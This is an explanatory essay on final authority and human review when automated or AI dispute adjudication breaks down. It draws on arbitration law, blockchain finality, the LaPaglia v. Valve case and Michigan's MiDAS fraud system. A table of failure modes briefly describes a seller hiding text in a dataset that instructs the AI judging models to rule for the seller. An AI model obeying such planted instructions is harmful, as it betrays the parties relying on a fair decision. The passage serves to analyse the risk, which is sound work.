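# Who holds final authority when automated adjudication of AI disputes breaks down

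## How automated dispute systems work

In automated adjudication, software or an AI model decides a dispute, with or without a human who signs the result. Its builders aim it mostly at disputes too small or too numerous for a court. The software can break down by giving a wrong answer, no answer, a manipulated answer, or an answer to a question it had no power to decide. Someone must then hold final authority, meaning that no one else in the system can reopen their decision. Courts, arbitrators and blockchain communities have each faced the question of who that should be and how a case should reach them.

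In an AI dispute, two AI agents (programs that act for a person or firm, for instance by buying things) may disagree about a deal, or people and firms may disagree about what an AI system did. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well merchants' websites serve buying agents, describes how a dispute over an agent's conduct could start. An agent had to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax, so the agent could not tell whether the stay was affordable. It declined to book because of the cancellation rule. If it had booked and the bill had exceeded the budget, its owner would have wanted to know what the page had shown, and the only evidence would have been the agent's own record. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposed specification for deciding whether an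 agent has done its job, describes a harder case. The agent has permission to buy, the payment is valid, and an honest merchant delivers exactly what the agent ordered, but the agent ordered the wrong thing.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that courts fail for agents because nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, but a person or firm usually stands behind the agent. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four questions: who is ultimately behind an action, on whose behalf it was taken, what the parties agreed, and how far the agent's authority reached. The first two help identify that person or firm. Answering all four requires a record. People who make a deal leave messages, drafts and signed copies, but across millions of agent transactions a day, the record may be partial, inconsistent between the parties, or absent, according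 to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*.

### An invented marketplace

In a hypothetical marketplace, AI agents buy and sell data, and the marketplace takes a commission on every completed sale. It has 10,000 disputes a month, and a panel of three AI models decides each one by majority vote. Buyers pay into escrow, an account that neither side can empty alone, and the money stays there until the buyer accepts the data or the panel rules.

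In one case, a buyer's agent refuses to pay $2,000 for a dataset listed as having 50,000 customer reviews, calling it defective because 10,000 of them are duplicates. The seller's agent replies that the listing didn't specify unique reviews. The two sides disagree about the number of duplicates, which somebody could check, and about what the listing meant, which takes judgment.

### From claim to enforcement

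A dispute starts when the buyer's agent files a claim stating what it bought, what is wrong and what remedy it wants. Software can already do this. The *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), an individual's draft for an internet standard, defines message formats that agents can use to file claims and submit evidence. Most common standards for agent commerce do not cover this step. GenLayer, a blockchain project with an AI adjudication product to promote, lists x402 (Coinbase's payment standard) and A2A (a protocol through which agents exchange tasks) among those that do not define how to resolve a dispute.

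The next step is evidence. Under the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that the American Arbitration Association helps to run, software computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact terms of a deal and records it with the payment. Either side can later prove which listing governed the sale, though not what its words meant. RAILS grades evidence by who vouches for it. An agent's bare report ranks lowest. The same report with the agent's cryptographic signature ranks slightly higher, since the signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true. A signed statement from an outside witness and a receipt from a disinterested outside system both rank above these, but de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan decline to rank them against each other because they establish different things. A record from tamper-resistant hardware ranks higher still, and a mathematical proof of correctness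 ranks highest. The parties agree in advance on the lowest grade of evidence that can support a payment.

AI models are used mainly for the first decision. On GenLayer, one panel member proposes a result, the others run the case independently and submit encrypted votes, and the majority decides. GenLayer justifies this design by Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority of independent judges, each right more often than not, is more likely to be right than any one of them. If each of the marketplace's three models decides correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. That leaves 1,040 wrong decisions a month, compared with 2,000 for a single model. If the three models always make the same mistakes, the panel also makes 2,000 wrong decisions, and adding more models that share those mistakes would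 not help. GenLayer's panel members run diverse models, which should make their errors less alike, but the theorem cannot be used to calculate by how much.

RAILS instead weights each vote by the voter's past reliability, and the weight drops to zero if the voter relied on even one piece of evidence below the agreed floor. Suppose the floor in the $2,000 case is outside receipts. Two models believe the buyer's agent's own count of duplicates and vote for a refund. The third relies only on a delivery receipt showing that 50,000 reviews arrived, and votes for the seller. The first two votes have zero weight, so the seller wins, although the receipt has no bearing on duplicates. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that a voter can still draw the wrong conclusion from admissible evidence. Their rule guarantees only that no payment rests on inadmissible evidence.

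The loser then has a challenge window, a fixed period for objecting before the result becomes permanent. In the marketplace example, the window lasts seven days. On GenLayer, anyone may appeal during the window but must post a bond, according to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*. The bond discourages frivolous appeals, and probably some good ones from parties with little money. If the buyer's agent does not notice the error or does not object, no one looks at the case again. This is a silent failure, an unreported breakdown that a review system relying on complaints will not catch.

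The designs differ on whether a human takes part in reviewing a challenged decision. On GenLayer, an appeal brings in a larger panel of AI models, further appeals can enlarge it again, and the last round is binding. No round includes a human judge. RAILS allows escalation, the transfer of a case from an automated decider to a human one, when the panel cannot reach a set level of confidence. It also puts a human on the panel from the start for the riskiest deals. But the human does not have final authority, because their answer counts as one more vote under the same evidence rule as the others. The models can outvote the human, and a human who relies on evidence below the required minimum has no vote.

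A decision is final when it can no longer be challenged by any ordinary route. In RAILS, this happens only when the evidence meets the required minimum, confidence is above a threshold, no serious conflict remains among the voters, and the challenge window has closed. Until then, any payment must be reversible. The last stage is enforcement, which moves the money. An escrow program can pay the winner as soon as the decision is final, whereas a person who wins in court may still have to chase the loser for payment.

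Some cases end without a decision. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports the July launch of an open standard for disputes between agents. In an earlier test version, listed as Internet Court (2026), an AI jury could find for either party or return "undetermined". RAILS similarly marks disputes that no escalation resolves as "unverifiable". The $2,000 must still be paid to someone or stay in escrow. The default outcome is what happens to a case when the final authority does not act, and it determines who gets the money in an undecided case.

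### Courts, arbitrators and blockchains

A court of appeal is a public body that reviews lower courts' decisions. In the English and American systems, a trial judge or jury hears the witnesses and finds the facts. Several appeal judges then work from the written record, look mainly for errors of law, and publish their reasons. A supreme court sits above them and chooses most of the cases it hears. The parties do not pick the judges or pay their salaries. This process takes months or years, and few people would go through it for $2,000. GenLayer's *FAQ* presents its AI panels as a first-instance layer that complements the courts, meaning that the panels hear a dispute first. They don't fully fit that role, because GenLayer also makes its final results irreversible on its own blockchain. A judge who disagreed could order a person to pay the money back but could not reopen the result there.

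Arbitration is a private process in which two parties agree by contract, often long before they quarrel, to let a neutral third person decide their disputes. The arbitrator's binding decision is called an award. The parties give up most of their right to appeal in exchange for speed and privacy. In the United States a court can set an award aside only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or showed bias, and courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, as the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). An award therefore stands even if it contains an ordinary mistake. Arbitration providers are starting to use AI and to take on disputes that involve it. The American Arbitration Association has an AI tool that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review. In July 2026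 it also set up a panel of arbitrators for fields that include commerce between AI agents, according to its *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract, and Digital Asset Disputes* (2026).

On a blockchain, code enforces a decision in place of an official. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. Operators called validators check and approve new entries, and on many blockchains they must deposit tokens, tradable units recorded on the chain, which they can lose for cheating. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. In the example from *The Agent Economy*, one agent hires another for a computing task and deposits the payment in a smart contract, which releases the money once the code has checked a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. This works well for computation but badly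 for the dataset, because a proof that the right file arrived doesn't show whether the file was any good. For this reason, *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol from an agent-commerce company, specifies that a valid proof does not establish that a party has kept its contract.

A smart contract cannot access information from outside the blockchain on its own, so it depends on a mechanism called an oracle to supply it. Some oracles settle contested facts by a vote of token holders, weighted by how many tokens each holds. The prediction market Polymarket sends its disputed outcomes to an oracle of this kind.

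Reversing a transaction on a blockchain takes collective action. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, finality is safe as long as fewer than a third of the validators are faulty or hostile. eth2book.info's *Technical Overview* explains why. If 33 of 100 validators are bad, they may stay silent, so the system must be able to decide after hearing from only 67. But the silent 33 may instead be honest validators with slow connections, in which case all 33 bad ones are among the 67. The other 34 are honest and still form a majority of the 67. With 34 bad validators, the honest ones could lose that majority. Once a transaction is final, no judge can order the network to undo it. The remaining option is a fork, which splits the blockchain or its community into two versions with different rules or histories, and each participant chooses which version to follow.

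### Two dangers in the $2,000 case

Suppose the marketplace's panel finds for the seller by two votes to one, the buyer's agent objects within the seven days, and the case goes to a human reviewer employed by the marketplace. If losers challenge 5% of decisions, the reviewer receives 500 cases a month. With 160 working hours, the reviewer can spend about 19 minutes on each, perhaps enough to open the file and look for duplicates. If the marketplace instead advertises human review of every decision, the same reviewer has under a minute per case, and the marketplace would need about 21 reviewers to give each case 20 minutes. With a minute, the reviewer reads the panel's summary, sees a majority for the seller, and approves it, as they would have approved a majority for the buyer. This is rubber-stamping, human review whose result does not depend on whether the machine was right. The panel in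 effect holds final authority, even though a human nominally reviewed the case.

The other danger is capture, meaning control or steady influence over a decider by a party with an interest in its decisions. The marketplace pays the reviewer and earns its commission only if the sale stands. The seller may list hundreds of datasets and bring in commission every week, while the buyer may never come back. These incentives can affect rulings even without a bribe, because a reviewer who often rules for buyers costs the marketplace money and can expect it to object. The marketplace also chooses the three models and writes their instructions, so it can shape the result in its own interest before any human sees the file.

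Protecting the reviewer from capture can make the panel's mistakes harder to correct. A reviewer who can reopen everything and overturn the panel freely is able to correct its mistakes, but that power also makes the reviewer worth capturing. Limiting review to obvious errors reduces the incentive for capture, but it also means the review will correct less. The marketplace could send challenges to someone it does not employ. That reviewer would depend less on the marketplace for income, but an outsider who knows little about the data trade may rely more on the panel's summary.

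## What it means to have the last word

A reviewer with final authority over the $2,000 dataset case can decide who is right and still be unable to transfer the money. "Final authority" covers four separate powers, each of which a different body can hold: deciding a case, enforcing the decision, changing the rule behind it, and appointing or removing the decider.

Suppose the marketplace sends challenged cases to an outside reviewer. A payment company holds the escrow money, the marketplace's owner writes the rules on what counts as a defect, and a committee of buyers and sellers hires and dismisses reviewers. The reviewer orders a refund because 10,000 of the 50,000 reviews are duplicates, and nobody can reopen that ruling. But the payment company could fail to release the money. The owner could rewrite the rules so that duplicates count towards a listing's total, which would deny later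 buyers a refund. The committee could replace the reviewer with someone who interprets listings more favourably to sellers. Only the reviewer has final authority in the strict sense, but the other three bodies largely determine whether the ruling is carried out and whether later cases are decided the same way.

Real contracts divide the powers in similar ways. Under section 5 of the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute behind most American arbitration, the parties can set a method for appointing an arbitrator in their contract, and a court appoints one if that method fails. The power to change the rule often stays with one side. Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, replaced the arbitration clause in its user agreement with one that sends disputes to court. It then asked a federal judge in Washington state to stop hundreds of gamers from arbitrating. Riley (2026) reported in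 *Valve's Pivot On Gamer Arbitrations Gives Wash. Judge Pause* that the judge seemed torn. A month later, the gamers argued that the judge had already rejected Valve's main argument, according to Riley (2026) in *Valve Gamers Queue Up Bid To Beat Antitrust Arbitration Fight*.

### The regress argument

If the reviewer can be wrong, it seems natural to want someone above the reviewer, and then someone above that person. The argument that this never ends has three premises:

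1. Every decider can err.
2. A decision that may be wrong needs review.
3. A reviewer is a decider.

If a decision needs review because whoever made it can err, the reviewer's decision needs review for the same reason, and so on without end. On this argument, any system that stops after two levels, or ten, stops arbitrarily.

The mere possibility of error may not call for review, even though all deciders, including reviewers, can err. Justice Robert Jackson gave a reason for this doubt in *Brown v. Allen*, a 1953 U.S. Supreme Court case about federal courts re-examining state criminal convictions. He wrote that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some percentage of the decisions because judges see things differently. A reversal does not prove that the second court did better justice. If a "super-Supreme Court" sat above his own, it would reverse many of his court's reversals too.

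The marketplace's figures support his point. Its AI panel is right 89.6% of the time if its three models err independently. Suppose a human who is right 90% of the time decided all 10,000 monthly disputes afresh, with errors unrelated to the panel's. The human would correct 936 wrong decisions and overturn 896 right ones, a net gain of 40 correct decisions from 1,832 reversals. A second reviewer of the same skill, placed above the first, would correct 900 wrong decisions and overturn 900 right ones, leaving the number of errors unchanged.

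Review works much better when something picks out the doubtful cases. If losers challenge 500 decisions and half of those are wrong, the same human reviewer corrects 225 and wrongly overturns 25. A more defensible premise is therefore that a decision needs review when the review will probably fix more errors than it introduces, by enough to justify the cost and delay. With that premise the regress stops, usually after one or two levels. Someone still has to decide where to stop, and may get it wrong, but they can set one stopping point for all cases and adjust it as results come in.

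### Final but wrong

Jackson also wrote that the justices were "infallible only because we are final". Taken literally, this would mean that a final ruling cannot be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with his point that a higher court would reverse many of them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished finality from infallibility with an example from games. Once a game has an official scorer, the score is what the scorer says it is, in the sense that no player can overrule him. But the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule. As *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) explains, that rule gives everyone else grounds for criticising a ruling they cannot change.

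Hart contrasted this with a game of "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides, so no ruling could be a mistake. He accepted that judges fill gaps in the law by making a limited amount of new law, but *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that he thought even this fell short of scorer's discretion.

The marketplace could have either kind of reviewer. If its terms entitle buyers to data that matches the listing, a final ruling for a seller who delivered 30,000 reviews would be wrong, and anyone could show why. The duplicates are closer to one of Hart's gaps, since "50,000 customer reviews" may not settle whether repeats count. If the terms instead let the marketplace resolve disputes at its sole discretion, there is no right answer to compare the human's with, so nobody can identify a mistake or detect rubber-stamping. A system therefore needs a rule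 that exists apart from its final decider, even when no one can enforce it against the decider.

### Who rules on jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is the power to decide a given dispute, and someone must rule on whether a decider has it. If the marketplace's panel alone rules on its own jurisdiction, it could hear a claim that nobody agreed to submit to it, such as one that the seller stole the reviews. If only a court can rule on the panel's jurisdiction, a party who expects to lose can stall by objecting to it.

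In arbitration law, arbitrators commonly rule on objections to their own jurisdiction, and courts can check those rulings. The main treaty on international arbitration, the New York Convention (Centre for International Law, *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, 1958), provides for court checks before arbitration and after the award. A court that receives a lawsuit covered by an arbitration agreement must send the parties to arbitration if one of them asks, unless it finds the agreement void, inoperative or impossible to perform. After the award, a court may refuse to enforce any part that goes beyond what the parties submitted to arbitration.

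American contracts often include a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide questions about the arbitrator's own jurisdiction. But a party can challenge that clause too. In a case against the games company AviaGames, a district court found both the arbitration agreement and its delegation clause unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, and the company appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2025). It made sense for judges to rule on this, because an arbitrator's power to uphold the clause would have come from the clause itself. The same problem arises when a court's own jurisdiction is disputed. By convention, the court may always decide that question, subject to appeal.

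### When a court may disturb an award

Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, reproduced in Justia's *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024), lists the grounds on which a federal court may set an award aside. They are:

- corruption, fraud or other improper means of obtaining the award;
- corruption or evident bias in an arbitrator;
- misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence;
- an arbitrator's exceeding their powers, or using them so badly that there is no definite award.

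Under *9 U.S.C. § 11* (Justia, 2023), a court can correct obvious errors, such as a miscalculated figure, and rulings on matters that nobody submitted to the arbitrator. In the dataset case, a court could correct a refund of $20,000 that should plainly have been $2,000. It could also set aside an award by an arbitrator who secretly owned part of the seller, but it could not change an award merely because the arbitrator had misread the listing.

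Under Article V of the New York Convention, a court may refuse to enforce an award made in another country if the arbitration agreement was invalid, a party had no proper notice or chance to present its case, the arbitrator decided matters the parties had not submitted, or the tribunal or its procedure departed from what the parties had agreed. It may also refuse if the award is not yet binding or a court in the award's home country has set it aside. Finally, it may refuse if its own country's law does not allow arbitration of the subject or if enforcement would violate that country's public policy. The law firm Erdem & Erdem stresses that these are the only grounds and that judges may not retry the merits. A refusal leaves the award in existence, so the winner can try again in another country where the loser has assets. The power to decide and the power to enforce can therefore belong to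 different states.

In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that parties cannot use a contract to expand the Act's grounds for overturning an award. A landlord and Mattel, a toy company, had arbitrated over the cost of cleaning up contaminated land. Their agreement required the district court to overturn any award that rested on a legal error or lacked substantial evidence. The arbitrator found for Mattel after deciding that Oregon's drinking-water statute was not an environmental law under the lease. The district court called this a legal error and threw out the award, and the arbitrator then found for the landlord.

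Justice Souter's majority opinion relied mostly on the Act's text, which says a court "must" confirm an award unless a listed ground applies. The listed grounds concern extreme conduct such as fraud, not honest mistakes. Souter added that if courts could fully review the law and evidence, arbitration would become a slow first round before litigation. In dissent, Justice Stevens replied that Congress had passed the Act mainly so that courts would enforce what parties agreed, and these parties had agreed, with a judge's approval, to a check on legal error. Each side's supporters predicted that a ruling for the other side would drive people away, either from arbitration or from the courts. Souter said the Court did not know who was right. His ruling covered only the Act's fast-track procedure and left open the possibility of wider review under state law.

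Narrow review lets some clear mistakes stand. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* describes an overtime-pay case in which both sides had agreed to pay their own legal fees on some settled counterclaims. The arbitrator awarded the employee fees without separating out that work, and the courts upheld the award. The employer was partly to blame because it had not reminded the arbitrator of the agreement. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld an award even though the arbitrators had failed to make sure the hearing was recorded and had allegedly kept interrupting the plaintiff, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Failure to Audio-Record Proceeding Doesn't Invalidate Arbitrators' Award* (2026).

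Some federal courts will also set aside an award for "manifest disregard of the law", a phrase that does not appear in section 10. *Hall Street* left the status of this ground unclear. *Personal Autonomy and Vacatur After Hall Street* argues that courts should drop such extra grounds because finality is arbitration's central virtue. Law360's *Justices Pass On Reviewing MS Drug Arbitration Feud* reports that the Supreme Court later declined a chance to clarify the phrase in a dispute about a multiple sclerosis drug.

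Souter's practical argument is persuasive for two companies that negotiated their contract and chose their arbitrator. It is weaker for the marketplace, where users click through standard terms and one AI panel decides thousands of cases. A misreading that a human arbitrator might make once could recur there every day. How much more a reviewer should be able to reopen is a question about the standard of review, but the marketplace can at least separate two of the powers by keeping old results final while someone corrects the panel's instructions for new cases.

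### Finality on a blockchain

Blockchain oracles use a weaker idea of finality. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, a study of Polymarket's records, calls an outcome oracle-final when no one can change it through the ordinary challenge route and the program that requested it can use it. Nechepurenko states that this does not make the outcome true, legally final, or irreversible on the blockchain itself. The definition has no counterpart to section 10, so an outcome secured by bribing voters would be as oracle-final as an honest one.

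The study also separates three events that traders tend to lump together. Resolution selects the outcome, settlement makes the payout enforceable against the money locked up behind the bets, and redemption is when a winner collects it. In the records that Nechepurenko examined, users proposed 159,447 outcomes and disputed 1,604, about 1%. Almost all the rest could become final without anyone testing them, so the lack of a dispute is only weak evidence that an outcome was right.

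Polymarket's records also show market creators using their power over the rule during a case. They issued 1,549 clarifications of what their questions meant. Nechepurenko found 1,711 matches between clarifications and requests for an outcome, and in 1,426 of these the clarification came after the request was created but before anyone had proposed an answer. A clarification at that stage could settle a close question before any token holder votes on it.

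### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia bought games on Steam. In October 2023 he brought an arbitration claim that Valve had broken antitrust law and that he had paid higher prices as a result, by his estimate $3,266.72 in all. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard the claim together with those of 22 other people and found for Valve in January 2025. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He objected that Saydah had combined the claims without his consent, although the Steam agreement let only a court decide whether it allowed collective arbitration. He also objected that Saydah had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share. Finally, he alleged that Saydah had outsourced the decision to AI, and so exceeded his powers under an agreement that promised a neutral arbitrator and a written statement of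 reasons.

The evidence that Saydah used AI was circumstantial. The hearing took 10 days and produced a 2,000-page record, and he issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief. Those 15 days included Christmas and New Year, and he had a trip to the Galápagos coming up. He had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club. The award contained uncited claims that, according to LaPaglia, were not in the record, including one about horror elements on the children's gaming platform Roblox. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether the Roblox paragraph was AI-written, and the response was yes.

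The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* quotes a filing in which Valve replied that the clerk's query was the only evidence. Valve added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own arbitration lawyer over citations that AI had made up. ChatGPT's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is very weak evidence. The uncited facts are better evidence that something went wrong, though a hurried human could have added them from memory. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a Canadian court set aside an award for overreliance on AI, but the American court never reached that question.

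On December 9, 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act contains rules about arbitration awards but does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction to apply those rules. A petitioner needs another basis, either a question of federal law or a dispute between citizens of different states worth more than $75,000. LaPaglia's original claims did involve federal antitrust law, but the Supreme Court held in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022) that a judge asked to confirm or set aside an award must determine jurisdiction from the petition itself, not the underlying dispute. LaPaglia's petition concerned his rights under an arbitration contract, which is generally a matter of state law.

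The amount at stake was also too small. The award was for zero dollars, and LaPaglia's damages, even tripled as antitrust law allows, would have come to $9,800.16. He argued that his legal fees would take the total past $75,000 if he won a new arbitration. The judge found that he had given no figures to support this, and that *Badgerow* would have stopped her from counting the fees anyway.

LaPaglia could probably have brought his complaint about AI to federal court if he had first sued there under federal antitrust law and the court had paused the case for arbitration. In May 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties*, which concerned a hotel worker who had sued before going to arbitration. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Clarifies Federal Jurisdiction to Enforce Arbitration Awards* explains that a federal court that had jurisdiction over a lawsuit and paused it for arbitration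 can later confirm or set aside the award, even with no separate basis for jurisdiction at that stage. LaPaglia had no such lawsuit because he had gone straight to arbitration. Even with one, LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) points out, he would still have had to prove that the use of AI took Saydah beyond his authority or amounted to manifest disregard of the law.

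State courts do not need a federal basis for jurisdiction, and Valve had already gone to one. In February 2025, six weeks before LaPaglia filed in California, it asked the Superior Court in King County, Washington, to confirm the award. By Valve's account, that court did so on June 30. Under Washington law, a court must confirm an award on request unless it modifies, corrects or sets it aside, according to CaseMine's *Wash. Rev. Code § 7.04A.220* (2005). In *Ghias v. Anderson*, a Washington appeals ruling, Hazelrigg (2025) calls the grounds for setting one aside "exceedingly narrow". They are slightly wider than the federal ones, because Washington courts treat a legal error visible on the face of the award as an excess of the arbitrator's powers, according to vLex's *§ 11.11 Review of Judgment On Arbitration Award*. That would have helped little against hidden reliance on AI, which an award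 need not reveal, but LaPaglia could have made his ordinary excess-of-powers argument in the Washington court.

By December 2025 it was probably too late to file a new petition. The federal Act gives a losing party three months to serve notice of a challenge, and LaPaglia had filed exactly three months after his lawyers received the award. State deadlines are similarly short, and a new petition would also have had to overcome the Washington court's confirmation of the award. The last court to rule on the award itself was therefore the one Valve had chosen.

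## Kinds of breakdown and what should send a case to a human

LaPaglia received a written award, found claims in it that he could not trace to the record, and objected within three months. A review system that relies on complaints works only if losing parties do something similar. Whether they can depends partly on how the automated decider failed. In the $2,000 dataset case, the decider could fail in five ways.

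| Breakdown | Example | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The panel counts 1,000 duplicate reviews when there are 10,000 | The losing side, if it can recount, or anyone else who opens the file |
| No answer | The models cannot agree, or the software crashes | Both parties and the marketplace, almost at once |
| Unclear rule | The listing does not specify whether duplicates count | The parties, who read it differently, or someone who compares similar cases |
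| Manipulated evidence | The seller hides text in the dataset that instructs the models to rule for the seller | Someone who checks the file against an independent source |
| Lack of jurisdiction | The panel rules on whether the seller stole the reviews, which nobody agreed to let it decide | A party who knows the limits of the panel's powers, a court or a regulator |

If the panel gives no answer, the failure is hard to overlook because the money stays in escrow and both sides want it. A wrong answer is easier to miss because it looks much like a right one. The winner may know that it is wrong but has no reason to report it, and the loser may not know what evidence the panel used.

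An unclear rule is hard to see in a single case. If the panel refunds one buyer for duplicates and refuses another, each decision can look reasonable by itself. Reversing one would not help the next buyer, so a human has to settle what such listings mean from then on.

### Four triggers

Cases usually go to a human because a party appeals. Appeals take the operator little effort because someone with money at stake looks for the errors, but that person must know about the decision and have the time and means to contest it. Signs of uncertainty, such as conflicting model outputs or low reported confidence, can also send a case to a human. This doesn't require a complaint, but it misses errors that the models make with high confidence.

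In a random audit, humans check randomly chosen cases, including ones nobody challenged. Because selection doesn't depend on suspicion, the audit can estimate the error rate for all decisions, but most individual errors fall outside the sample and stay uncorrected. In an outside order, a court, regulator or legislature tells the operator to reopen cases. The order can cover thousands of closed decisions and compel a reluctant operator to review them, but it tends to come late.

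### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process. MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' wage reports. If an employer supplied only a quarterly total, the software spread it evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 early in the quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in every week on benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in a similar way.

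MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. If they answered the second question with "I needed the money", the software recorded intentional fraud, even if they had denied giving false information intentionally. It did the same if they didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the state could take it from tax refunds and wages.

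People had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. But because MiDAS searched six years of past claims, many notices went to online accounts that people no longer checked or homes they had left. When the post office returned letters, the software kept sending mail to the same addresses. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes the case of Kristen Mendyk, whose notices went to a former address. The state collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. By her account, she learned of the fraud findings only when she tried to claim benefits again in 2017. She conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake, which MiDAS had no means of distinguishing from a lie.

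In its first review, in 2016, the agency examined 22,427 of the findings and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The full review took until August 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that it covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, about 44,000 in all. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total.

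In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had not intended fraud but had still received money they were not entitled to. Many other errors came from a bad rule that the software had applied as instructed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 72% of the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement, the original finding rested on averaging wages, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. Staff who made fraud decisions could use the same decision trees as the software, so their involvement was a weak check on the trees.

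Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also point to a data-import problem that claimants could not have seen and that led MiDAS to accuse people based on incomplete information.

There were few appeals, but judges upheld only 8% of the misrepresentation findings that came before them, according to a state audit covered in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Such a low rate is a good reason to check decisions that nobody has appealed, but the full check came much later, after pressure from several sources. Claimants sued state officials in April 2015. That August, the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, stopped the automated fraud decisions because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern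 District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees and that his advice was not followed.

In September 2015 a Labor Department official told Moffet-Massey, the agency's director, that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". On that view, MiDAS never had jurisdiction, and even its correct findings were invalid. Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. The department formally ruled against the agency in November. A claimant reading a notice could hardly have been expected to recognise a problem that the director had missed.

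An outside order eventually sent the remaining cases to human reviewers. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Congressman Sander Levin called for a review of every case after the 93% figure came out. The agency agreed to review automated findings when it settled the claimants' lawsuit in February 2017, and by August it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan Public also reports that the state fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. That much money gives a state some reason not to look for errors. A separate damages suit against two agency supervisors failed on appeal. Sutton (2023), writing for the appeals court, held that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

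### Why reversal rates mislead

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide health cover in place of the U.S. government's standard plan for older people. They often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but the published figures do not separate software decisions from staff decisions. The programme is useful here because it has data from both appeals and an audit.

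KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of them, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. We can't assume that about 80% of all denials were wrong, because people who appeal are more likely to have a strong case, a serious illness or a doctor willing to do the paperwork.

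The appeals figures alone barely narrow down what share of insurers' denials were wrong. About 380,000 of roughly 470,000 appeals led to reversals. Even if every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

An audit can narrow this range. HHS OIG (2022), the inspector general's office of the federal health department, had reviewers check denials against Medicare's coverage rules. The sample was random and came from 15 large insurers, according to the American Hospital Association's *OIG Medicare Advantage coverage denials raise health care access concerns* (2022). ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that it included 247 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019, and that the reviewers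 objected to 33 of them, or 13%. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials, so using the reversal rate as the error rate would have overestimated the share of wrong denials about sixfold.

Even so, appeals left many of the errors uncorrected. According to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, so insurers reversed about six of every 100 denials. The audit implies that about 13 of every 100 should have been approvals. Even if all six reversals were among those 13, about seven wrong denials still stood. This estimate is rough because a sample of 247 has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

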